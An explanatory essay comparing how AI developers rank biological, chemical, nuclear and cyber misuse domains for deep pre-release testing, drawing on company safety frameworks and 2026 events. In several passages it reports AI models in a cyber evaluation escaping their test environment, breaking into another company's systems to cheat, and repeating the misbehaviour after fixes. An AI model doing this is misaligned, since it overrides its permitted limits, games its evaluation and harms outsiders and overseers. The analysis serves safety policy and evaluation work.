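# How AI Developers Should Rank Catastrophic Misuse Domains for Testing

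## What developers rank and why they must choose

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests whether the model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Some of these tests are automated, and the company can run them on every version it trains. Others take time from biologists, weapons specialists or security experts, and sometimes from outside organisations. No company has the people, money or time to study every danger that thoroughly for each release, so companies have to decide which dangers get the deepest tests, and most have put biology first.

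The companies' own documents show the shortage. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In the October 2024 entry, the company admits that it finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It then doubled the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. OpenAI is under pressure because it releases models more often than it used to. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it runs quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and occasionally a deeper study to check that the quick tests still work. Meta has no fixed set of tests. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company typically examines the risk of cyberattack more closely when a model reaches a certain standard at coding.

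Quick tests can cover every danger on a company's list. The hard choice concerns the deep studies.

### The basic terms

A *misuse domain* is a field in which people could use an AI model to cause harm, such as cyberattacks. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how much it helps people do something. A company might have a model attack practice networks and count how many it breaks into.

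A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, by what general route, and what part AI would play. In one of Meta's threat models, attackers use an AI model to break into an organisation with ordinary defences and hold it to ransom, for much less money or time than they would need without advanced AI. Meta develops threat models before it designs evaluations. It starts from a catastrophe it wants to prevent, sketches the routes that could lead there, works out what abilities a model would need on each route, and designs tests for those abilities. Without a threat model, nobody can say how much danger a test score represents.

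A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. By OpenAI's account, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

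*Uplift* is the extra success people have with an AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If 20 in 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 30 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

That definition doesn't specify which tools people "would otherwise use", and developers choose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023. Against any of these baselines, a new model can show large uplift even if it adds nothing to what a rival's model already offers the public. Google DeepMind accounts for this later, when it decides whether the remaining risk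 is acceptable, by considering what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them.

### Danger, AI's share of it, and the worth of a test

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how much damage it would do. *Expected damages* put the two into one figure: multiply the probability of each possible harm by its size, then add up the results. For harms with probabilities $p_i$ and sizes $d_i$,

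$$\text{expected damages} = \sum_i p_i \, d_i .$$

Suppose two domains each have one possible attack. The attack in domain A would cost $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, while the one in domain B would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.01% chance. Expected damages are $100 million a year in both, but the two threats would be very different to live under, and anyone who cares most about the worst outcomes will still want to rank B first.

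If an AI model raises the chance of the attack from 10% to 15% in A and from 0.01% to 0.02% in B, it adds $50 million a year in expected losses in A and $100 million in B. The model's contribution is twice as large in B, even though the two domains were equally dangerous without it.

The next deep study may still belong in the domain that ranked lower. Suppose A ranked below B, but the developer has good evidence that the model helps with B, has strong safeguards for it, and knows almost nothing about A. Another study of B would probably confirm what the developer believes and not change what it does. The developer should study A next, because that study might show that the model needs safeguards it does not have.

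A developer can rank domains by how dangerous they are, by how much of that danger AI adds, or by how valuable one more test would be, and may get a different order each time. Arguments about priorities often use a claim about one of these to support a conclusion about another. For example, "a pandemic would be worse than a power cut" is a claim about danger. It doesn't show that AI makes pandemics much more likely, let alone that a company should spend its next month of testing on biology.

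The danger of a domain exists with or without AI. It depends on how hard a harmful outcome is to achieve and how severe it would be, two factors that are easy to confuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, pictures each harmful outcome behind a gate whose height represents only the difficulty of reaching it. A nuclear weapon lies behind a very high gate, so an extremely severe harm may have a low probability.

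How much AI adds to the danger depends heavily on who is using the model. Causing a catastrophe takes money, skill, materials and access, and AI can supply only some of what a person lacks. It may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it does not provide centrifuges. The same model can therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal and a novice with no equipment very little, or the reverse if the novice lacks only expertise. Anthropic's policy reflects this by setting two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers people with a basic technical background who want to make or obtain known kinds of weapon. The other covers well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists to develop something new.

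Google DeepMind comes closest to writing expected damages into a threshold. Its main misuse thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a baseline without generative AI. This phrase covers both AI's contribution and the size of the harm. The framework does not attach a probability to the phrase, so it defines what to look for without calculating the expected harm.

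The value of a test is the least discussed of the three quantities, though it is the one that should determine how developers spend their testing budgets. It depends on whether a good test exists. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where sudden progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess than the others. It also expects progress in AI research to speed up every other threat. Ease of measurement is a reasonable basis for choosing a test, since an uninformative study of a graver danger would waste the same specialists' time. But relying on it can steadily draw attention towards whatever is easiest to score.

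A test is also worth less when the developer can act safely without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove the model has reached it. Where OpenAI could not rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. A company that does this has to add safeguards and inconvenience honest users, but it avoids a long study to settle the question and frees its specialists to work on something else.

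Deep tests can even cause harm themselves. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. CSIS treats the episode as evidence of how capable the models had become. It also shows that realistic cyber testing can harm outsiders, a risk that a written biology exam does not carry.

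### The lists now in force

OpenAI's rules for choosing what to track draw on all three quantities. A domain becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures at every release its framework covers, if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the AI capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which is a matter of danger. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools. Finally, it must be immediate or beyond remedy. Meta uses four of the same conditions. It has no separate condition for measurement, although it asks for scenarios that it can simulate.

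Conditions of this kind determine which domains are on the list, but not how they rank. A very dangerous domain can be left off because it fails a condition on measurement or novelty.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, names twelve developers with policies of this general type, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The table shows four developers' lists. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

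| Developer and policy | Version | Misuse domains with thresholds | Other risks with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (known kinds; novel kinds) | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
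| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory) | AI research; misalignment |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity, including large-scale fraud | Loss of control |

OpenAI's entry may change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026 and had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards.

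Chemical and biological weapons are the only misuse domain on all four lists. Cyberattack is on every list except Anthropic's. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN category, while OpenAI puts them under "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and measurement methods but has not yet set thresholds.

The same company can also keep different lists for different purposes. OpenAI's document for regulators covers cyber offence, all of CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a longer list than the one in its own framework. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require the largest developers to test for four kinds of risk, including offensive cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control. A domain's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it harmless.

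Listed domains do not always get equal treatment. OpenAI's document for regulators has a CBRN heading, but the thresholds under it for stronger safeguards mention only biological and chemical threats. Of these two, OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations, and it also uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons. Among Google DeepMind's misuse domains, only CBRN has a lower, early threshold for harm that would be "significant but not severe". Meta's framework gives no domain obvious priority. Because the lists themselves are unranked, the evidence that biology comes first is mostly in details like these.

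### The rival positions

There are three positions on which domains should get the deep studies. The prevailing one puts biology first, chiefly because an engineered or released disease might kill so many people. Its main rival ranks cyberattack as high or higher. Supporters can cite CSIS's judgement that cyber threats are materialising faster than those in other domains, because the whole operation takes place on computers and developers train their models heavily on code. The third position is that developers should test chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons separately, instead of relying on biological results as a proxy or leaving these weapons for later. Supporters of the three positions disagree about how severe a harm must be to count, and a high enough threshold excludes most cyberattacks and chemical weapons from the start. They also disagree about how much AI adds in each domain,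 which means weighing a fast-growing contribution to moderate harms against a smaller or less certain contribution to enormous ones. Finally, they disagree about whether any method can put such different risks on one scale. The candidates are event trees (which split an attack into steps and give each a probability), the pooled judgement of specialists, and models of attackers who choose their weapon taking the defences into account.

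## The case for testing biology first

The fullest published argument for putting biology first is in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series assessing the danger from all the company's models together. Anthropic studies many other harms, from bad advice about suicide to disruption of the job market, but for catastrophes it believes it will build better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many. This is partly because a safeguard built for one risk often helps with others. An appendix explains how it chooses those risks.

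### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic looks first for threats with high expected damages, meaning those that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. Its staff sometimes make rough numerical estimates and sometimes reason informally about which threats would score high. Next, AI must clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create.

Anthropic also considers past attacks, giving lower priority to kinds that have been rare or not very damaging unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It weighs other factors too, including whether work on this threat would prepare the company for others and how hard the threat is to detect early and respond to. The harder early detection and response are, the more sense it makes to concentrate on prevention.

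These criteria have no weights, so two people could apply them to the same facts and rank the threats differently. They also don't show how to rank a threat that is enormous but improbable, since it scores high on one half of the first criterion and low on the other. Ranking it would require an estimate of its expected damages.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with five changes to the company's safety policy since February, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. None of the five is a change to the criteria. The list covers only the policy, so Anthropic could have reworded the appendix, but its choice of threats barely changed. Chemical and biological weapons are still the only misuse domain among the core threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found it "odd, even now" that Anthropic had left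 out cyberattacks, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August wording is "functionally substitute". Thezvi thinks replacing scarce human experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path and could miss other ways a model might contribute.

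### How the criteria lead to pandemics

Anthropic begins its case by noting that individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, for reasons that may never become clear. If they had chemical or biological weapons, they might kill far more people. The argument therefore requires only that AI make existing violence more lethal, not that it make anyone more violent.

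Anthropic uses natural pandemics to gauge the possible damage from biological misuse. It cites an International Monetary Fund projection that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Anthropic also cites, puts the total harm to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, within a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. A third source gives an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths worldwide. Earlier pandemics killed a larger share of the population. The 1918 influenza killed about 2% of the world's people, and the Black Death killed about 30% of Europe's.

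Anthropic argues that damage on that scale makes the expected harm substantial even if people rarely attempt an attack. It therefore prioritizes threats with pandemic potential within biology. A contagious disease can keep spreading after an attack, whereas a chemical attack would probably have to be repeated many times to do comparable damage.

AI developers need to consider whether their models make a threat more likely, as well as how large it is. A large asteroid could do more damage than any pathogen, but no language model makes an impact more likely. Anthropic argues that would-be biological attackers lack knowledge, skill and automation, and that a capable model might supply these, raising novices to the level of experts. For nuclear and radiological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic thinks access to materials is the tighter constraint. If lack of knowledge is what has held back biological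 attackers, an attack that succeeds with a model's help would probably have failed without it, and the harm is attributable to AI.

Anthropic qualifies this step. It says that how much of the damage to attribute to AI would depend on how much the model helped the attackers and what they would have done without it, and it claims only that AI's role could be significant in some circumstances. It also expects that a non-expert would need persistent guidance over weeks or months, so a model that gives one good answer may add very little. Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and cannot easily get from a text. The more this knowledge matters, the less a chatbot can help. Trials of what people achieve with a model bear directly on this question and belong with the evidence on uplift.

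Anthropic also regards robust defences against biological and chemical weapons as hard to build, in contrast to the defences people can mount against cyberattacks. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner repair it, and the repair can reach millions of machines in days. A vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. For novel weapons, Anthropic finds it hard to imagine how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the AI-assisted risk.

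Anthropic judges that defence is harder against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, but it does not compare particular defences to support this. Faster vaccine design or better disease surveillance would weaken the claim. The claim would also be weaker if cyberdefence is worse than Anthropic assumes, which is possible because many organisations are slow to install security patches. The contrast is still plausible for an outbreak already under way, because every week of delay lets the disease spread further.

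The argument about warning signs bears most directly on testing. Anthropic points out that a biological attack might come with no early signs, and that rare catastrophes give people little chance to respond by trial and error. Criminals attack computer systems constantly, so a developer that underestimates how much its model helps hackers may learn of the mistake from a series of smaller incidents. In biology, the first clear evidence of a mistake might be a pandemic. When developers can learn little from incidents, they have to get more of their evidence from tests before release, which makes each test more valuable. This argument would hold even if biological attacks and cyberattacks had the same expected damages.

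### OpenAI's narrower reason

OpenAI offers much less argument for prioritizing biological evaluations. A footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* gives only one reason, that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. OpenAI repeated this reason in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

Both documents compare biology with chemistry, and neither passage mentions cyberattack. OpenAI's stated reason therefore supports testing biological capabilities before chemical ones, but it does not show that the company would put biology ahead of cyber if it could run only one deep study.

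OpenAI's descriptions of its highest thresholds for biology and cyberattack give a little more support to the view that biology has the worse worst case. OpenAI writes that spreading the ability to create a severe new biological threat could cause millions of deaths, with "few available societal safeguards". It writes that hacking military or industrial systems could lead to a "catastrophe", but gives no number of deaths. However, it requires the same halt to development at both thresholds.

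### Which biological abilities to test

"Biology first" is still a vague instruction, because biology covers everything from crop breeding to vaccine research. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, try to make it more precise in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They observe that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society and that only some limited areas threaten large-scale harm, so they argue that tests should concentrate on those areas.

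At the time, developers and governments had not agreed on which biological risks were most worth reducing. The few published studies tested for different dangers under different assumptions. The two most recent measured whether people with access to a language model could plan an attack better than people with a search engine. Pannu and colleagues think this question is ambiguous and too narrow, since an attack takes more than a competent plan and a dangerous outbreak can begin by accident. The question is also hard to apply to models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, which may be unable to write a plan but could still help with dangerous research.

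They would ask instead whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of high-consequence harm to the public, regardless of anyone's intent. By high-consequence risks they mean those that

> substantially simplify, accelerate or enable biological work

capable of causing new pandemics in people, animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. This definition is wider than "bioweapons" in some directions, since it takes in accidents, livestock and crops. In another direction it is much narrower. A poisoning that killed dozens of people would be a terrible crime, but it would not be what these tests are for.

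Pannu and colleagues argue in part that a harm of this size may be hard to stop once it begins and could reach every country. Information is also hard to recall. They support rules requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, but warn that once a dangerous design is public, people in places without such rules can use it. They conclude that developers should test models before release, while there is still time to add safeguards.

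Pannu and colleagues also doubt that natural diseases show how dangerous a pathogen can be. Evolution tends to favour pathogens that can coexist with their hosts, because extreme virulence can reduce a pathogen's chances of long-term survival. A 2006 report from the US National Academies, which they cite, concluded that people could probably engineer agents as virulent as any found in nature, or perhaps far worse. If so, Anthropic's figures from COVID-19 and the Black Death may understate the worst case.

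To show that AI might matter, the authors take a list of technical obstacles that a National Academies panel published in 2018 and match them with AI developments that could reduce each one, now or in the future. The exercise, which the authors call illustrative, shows where a tester might look but does not measure how much any obstacle has been reduced. The authors also had little experimental evidence, since neither of the two planning studies found a statistically significant benefit from the models of 2023. The authors replied that such small studies could not predict what later models would do, and models have since improved greatly.

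The approach Pannu and colleagues take has one practical advantage that Anthropic's broader case lacks. They expect AI to bring immense benefits to medicine and agriculture, and a narrow list of dangerous abilities lets developers restrict those abilities and leave most research alone. However, their comparison covers only the life sciences, so a developer can use it to divide up the testing time set aside for biology but not to decide how much time biology should get.

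### A large number times an uncertain one

These arguments rest mainly on severity. Proponents concede that attacks are rare and that one causing a pandemic is improbable, but they argue that the potential harm is large enough to outweigh both points. Whether it is depends on the probability of such an attack, which nobody knows well.

Suppose a deliberate pandemic would cost $16 trillion, the figure for COVID-19's harm to the United States, while smaller attacks in another domain reliably cost $1 billion a year. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected annual cost is $16 billion and it easily ranks first. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected annual cost is $160 million and it ranks second. These probabilities are invented, but so few people have attempted such an attack that nobody could tell from past cases which is closer to the truth.

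Anthropic also bases its estimate of the damage on natural pandemics, but its estimate of the likelihood on terrorism, where by its own account chemical and biological attacks have been "rare with limited casualties". Judged only on past attacks, biology would do badly on Anthropic's third criterion, which lowers the priority of threats that have seldom done much harm. It meets the criterion through an exception for cases where AI might change the pattern. That exception depends on the bottleneck argument that attacks have been rare because few attackers had the knowledge. If that is right, AI could make attacks much more common. AI would change less if the reason is that few people want to start a pandemic, or that most of those who try fail at the laboratory work.

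Anthropic acknowledges that the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks is uncertain. It says that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, citing GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on how to estimate risk from test results. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, notes in the report that experts disagree about how seriously to take such threats, especially from people acting alone. Anthropic adds that its own tests are hard to interpret because it does not know how skilled the attackers would be and has to use harmless tasks as stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

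Novel weapons could cause a catastrophe only if a well-resourced group tried to design something unprecedented, succeeded, and then released it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still ranks the threat high because it expects the damage to exceed that of any threat outside its short list.

This kind of reasoning lets anyone claim that a still worse but less likely catastrophe should come first. Anthropic tries to prevent this by requiring a clear role for AI and a check against history, but for novel weapons both requirements depend on expert judgement because there is no past case to examine. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on its threat models for known weapons. Specialists like these are well placed to judge which biological threats are worst, but they have no special advantage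 in judging whether biology is a worse threat than cyberattack.

Even a developer's view of its own contribution to the risk can change. In February Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and it described automatic filters that block dangerous answers as one of the main protections. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that those filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, over a period ending in April 2026. According to thezvi, the August report also changes the February rating from "very low" to "low". He doubts that these labels have strict definitions, which makes it hard to know how large the correction was.

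### Whether a modest rise is enough

Anthropic argues that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of a catastrophic biological attack should be a high priority, although the probability is uncertain. A developer does not need to know the probability precisely if the damage would be so large that any realistic value calls for action. Uncertainty is also not a reason for less concern, because the true probability may be higher than the best guess as easily as lower. And since a pandemic may come without warning, a company that waits for firm evidence might not get it until the pandemic has begun.

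This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before taking precautions. It is weaker as a way of ranking domains, because the same proportional rise in risk can add very different amounts of expected harm. Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic suggests that if AI made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from that increase would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. That is correct, but the added harm is small if the catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with. With damage of $16 trillion, a 50% rise from a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds $800 million a year in expected losses, while the same rise from 1 in a million adds $8 million. The first figure might well justify biology's place at the top of the list and the second would not, so the answer needs an estimate of how likely an attack was before AI.

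Anthropic has not extended its strongest filters to everything that might help with novel weapons, because doing so could slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It is not sure that any way of making the risk from such weapons very low would do society more good than harm. So even for the most severe biological risks, where the argument from the scale of harm is strongest, Anthropic does not treat a possible increase in risk as sufficient reason to apply every available safeguard.

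Developers may also have reason to protect against a risk without needing to test for it further. Anthropic already gives its most capable models strong protections against misuse for known weapons, regardless of what another expensive trial might find. It therefore reserves its more expensive human uplift trials for weaker models, where the results could decide which protections they get. The risk from novel weapons is still an open question for its strongest models, so testing for it could change what the company does. It finds these tests the hardest to design because it has not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from AI would matter most.

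## The case for ranking cyberattack as high or higher

People are already committing cybercrimes with AI, while the case for biology depends on a catastrophe that has not happened. In September, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) described groups that had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic tries to judge how much more harm each group did with AI than it would have done without it. It thinks commentators focus too much on AI that writes exploits, code that takes advantage of security flaws. It sees more danger in AI that helps attackers throughout an operation, because they can then work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

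Case studies cannot measure that difference well, because nobody ran the same attacks without a model and Anthropic can describe only the abuse it noticed. They do show that real attackers find the models useful, whereas in biology most of the evidence of usefulness comes from tests and volunteers.

CSIS, the Washington think tank, says cyber is ahead because developers can train a model most easily on skills that are easy to check. A computer can test code by running it, but a person has to do an experiment to test a laboratory protocol. Models have therefore improved especially fast at coding, which is much of what hacking requires. CSIS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish alone has been doubling every few months.

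Cyberattacks also require fewer steps between a model's output and the harm. A propagandist with a model still needs an audience, and a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials and a laboratory. In a cyberattack, the model can work directly with the code and networks, so it can do part of the attacker's job as well as give advice. CSIS expects this to make attacks more severe as well as more common, since models can search for flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts can.

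CSIS bases this argument on how much AI adds to the threat and how soon, and does not claim that the worst cyberattack would be worse than the worst pandemic. It also thinks the same abilities can help defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. CSIS therefore warns against restricting such models too heavily and wants defenders to have them before attackers do. But a developer can give defenders that head start only if it tests what a model can do before releasing it.

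Proponents of ranking biology higher reply that cyberattacks are frequent, so a developer that underestimates its model should get some warning before anything terrible happens. That assumes the developer will act on the warning. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI found its models misbehaving in training weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models were misbehaving in the same way again.

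### OpenAI slows down for Astra

The clearest sign that a developer takes cyber as seriously as biology came on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had placed its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

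A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

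On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, and the early evidence about Astra. It argued that models become more dangerous to develop and test as they become more capable, and that its security, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour had to stay ahead of the danger. The new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

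The delay of OpenAI's Astra model might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. A small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, and people doing defensive work would get them later. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the limits on access would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses.

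These decisions support the case for cyber. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February, so its models went from High to Critical within seven months. The tests were also worth running, because a few days of evaluation almost immediately changed what the company did. Another biological study is less likely to have that effect at a company that already applies its strongest biological safeguards. Quick automated tests were not enough. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, which left no room to measure anything stronger, and OpenAI relied partly on expert-led assessments. Biology and cyber compete for expensive studies of this kind.

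They are weaker evidence about misuse. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which its own models did the hacking and no criminal directed them. OpenAI now plans for severe cyber harm both from people who misuse a model and from a model that acts without permission. A model acting without permission can cause damage before release, while the company is still training or testing it.

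Strictly, harm by that second route should not count towards cyber's place in a ranking of misuse domains. It still matters for the testing budget, because developers can learn something about both dangers by studying how well a model can hack, whereas they learn mostly about misuse by studying whether it can guide a novice through laboratory work.

OpenAI also defines "Critical" separately for each domain, so its levels do not compare domains with one another. A model that reaches Critical in cyber is extremely good at hacking, but that doesn't show that hackers using it could do as much damage as a released pathogen.

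### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

The Anthropic policy in force since July contains no cyber threshold, and the company's August *Risk Report* has no chapter on cyberattack. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, calls cyber "the single heaviest driver of change" in it. According to the blogger, cyber drove a change of rating, a decision about how long to keep customers' data, and the discussion of how to prevent model theft.

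In a later report on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. The danger that a model might hack on its own initiative therefore affects one of Anthropic's formal ratings, while the danger that people might use it to hack has no rating of its own.

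In its June proposal to governments, however, Anthropic counts offensive cyber operations among the four risks they should put first. It considers the possible harm from all four grave and hard to undo, and thinks advanced AI could plausibly help cause it soon. The proposal would require the largest developers to publish an overall assessment of each risk at least every six months. Anthropic's August report would not meet that requirement for cyber, so the company would have to publish that assessment elsewhere.

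Anthropic does cover cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sorts models into tiers for each. It exists to satisfy SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and other regulations, whereas Anthropic describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and as its view of what best practice should be. The company also runs many cyber evaluations and publishes the results when it releases a model.

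Anthropic therefore does pay attention to cyberattack. The dispute is about whether cyberattack belongs in the policy that the company reserves for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. For each threat with a threshold in that policy, Anthropic plans protections, recommends a safety standard for the whole industry, and has to assess the threat in every *Risk Report*. The policy includes none of this for cyberattack.

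Anthropic has nevertheless held models back over their hacking ability. In April it kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its scaling policy. One reading in the discussion is that the policy failed to catch a dangerous model. Another is that the policy was never meant to cover the specific danger this model posed, which Anthropic handled by limiting the release.

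The company's concern has grown since then. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to help protect power grids, water systems, transport networks and widely used free software, and admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November the company delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was not good enough. On 2 December, the July policy was still the current version on Anthropic's updates page.

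The commentator thezvi objects to the omission of cyber. He acknowledges the argument that it may be "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", but writes that "in practice I think you need to deal with it."

Anthropic's defenders could answer that the company does deal with cyberattack, and the delays of 2026 are good evidence for them. Even thezvi expects a leading lab to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold, whatever the exact wording. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem like good release decisions so far. But he worries that companies find reasons to relax their rules when a release is near, so he wants them to commit in advance and keep those commitments. The delays show that Anthropic was willing to wait on those occasions, but they do not commit it to waiting next time, when a competitor may be ahead. The objection seems right on this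 point, unless cyberattack falls short of the harms the policy is for.

### Whether a cyberattack can be catastrophic

Part of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's use of two definitions of catastrophic risk. In its policy, the company deliberately avoids any legal definition and reserves the term for risks of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel weapons, it sets the threshold at consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In its advice to governments, it follows the California law and includes a model's material contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage".

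A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify under the legal definition and still be far less severe than COVID-19. The two lists may therefore be consistent, with one covering a wider range of disasters than the other. But the policy's wording does not clearly exclude cyberattacks, because one that stopped payments or electricity across several countries for weeks might well destabilize global systems.

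#### Deaths

Developers have published much less about how many people a cyberattack could kill than about deaths from disease. OpenAI's framework, for instance, gives a scale of deaths for biological threats but not for cyberattacks. In its October announcement, Anthropic identifies the systems whose failure would be most likely to hurt people and warns that government-backed hackers have spent years getting into these systems to be able to disrupt them. This describes how exposed the systems are, but not how many people would die if they were disrupted.

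A cyberattack could kill on a large scale only by disrupting something physical that people depend on, such as power or clean water. The disruption would have to outlast emergency supplies and be beyond what staff could fix by hand. It would probably also have to affect many places at once, because otherwise neighbouring regions could send help. Each of these requirements makes mass death from a cyberattack less likely, and none of them applies to a pathogen that spreads by itself.

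AI could make some of the conditions easier to meet. Attacking many organisations at once has required many skilled people, and CSIS expects models to relieve the shortage of them. Governments that already have access to critical systems may gain less than criminal groups from a model's help with breaking in, though they could still use it to work on more targets. None of this shows how many people would die. If only deaths count, the reply that thezvi credits to the other side is plausible, and biology has the better claim to first place. But that reply is a claim about what seems likely, and no developer has published an estimate supporting it that could be compared with the figures for pandemics.

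#### Economic loss

The reply is harder to defend once economic losses count. Anthropic counts them for biology, citing the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost to show how much damage a biological attack might do, so it cannot consistently leave them out for cyberattacks.

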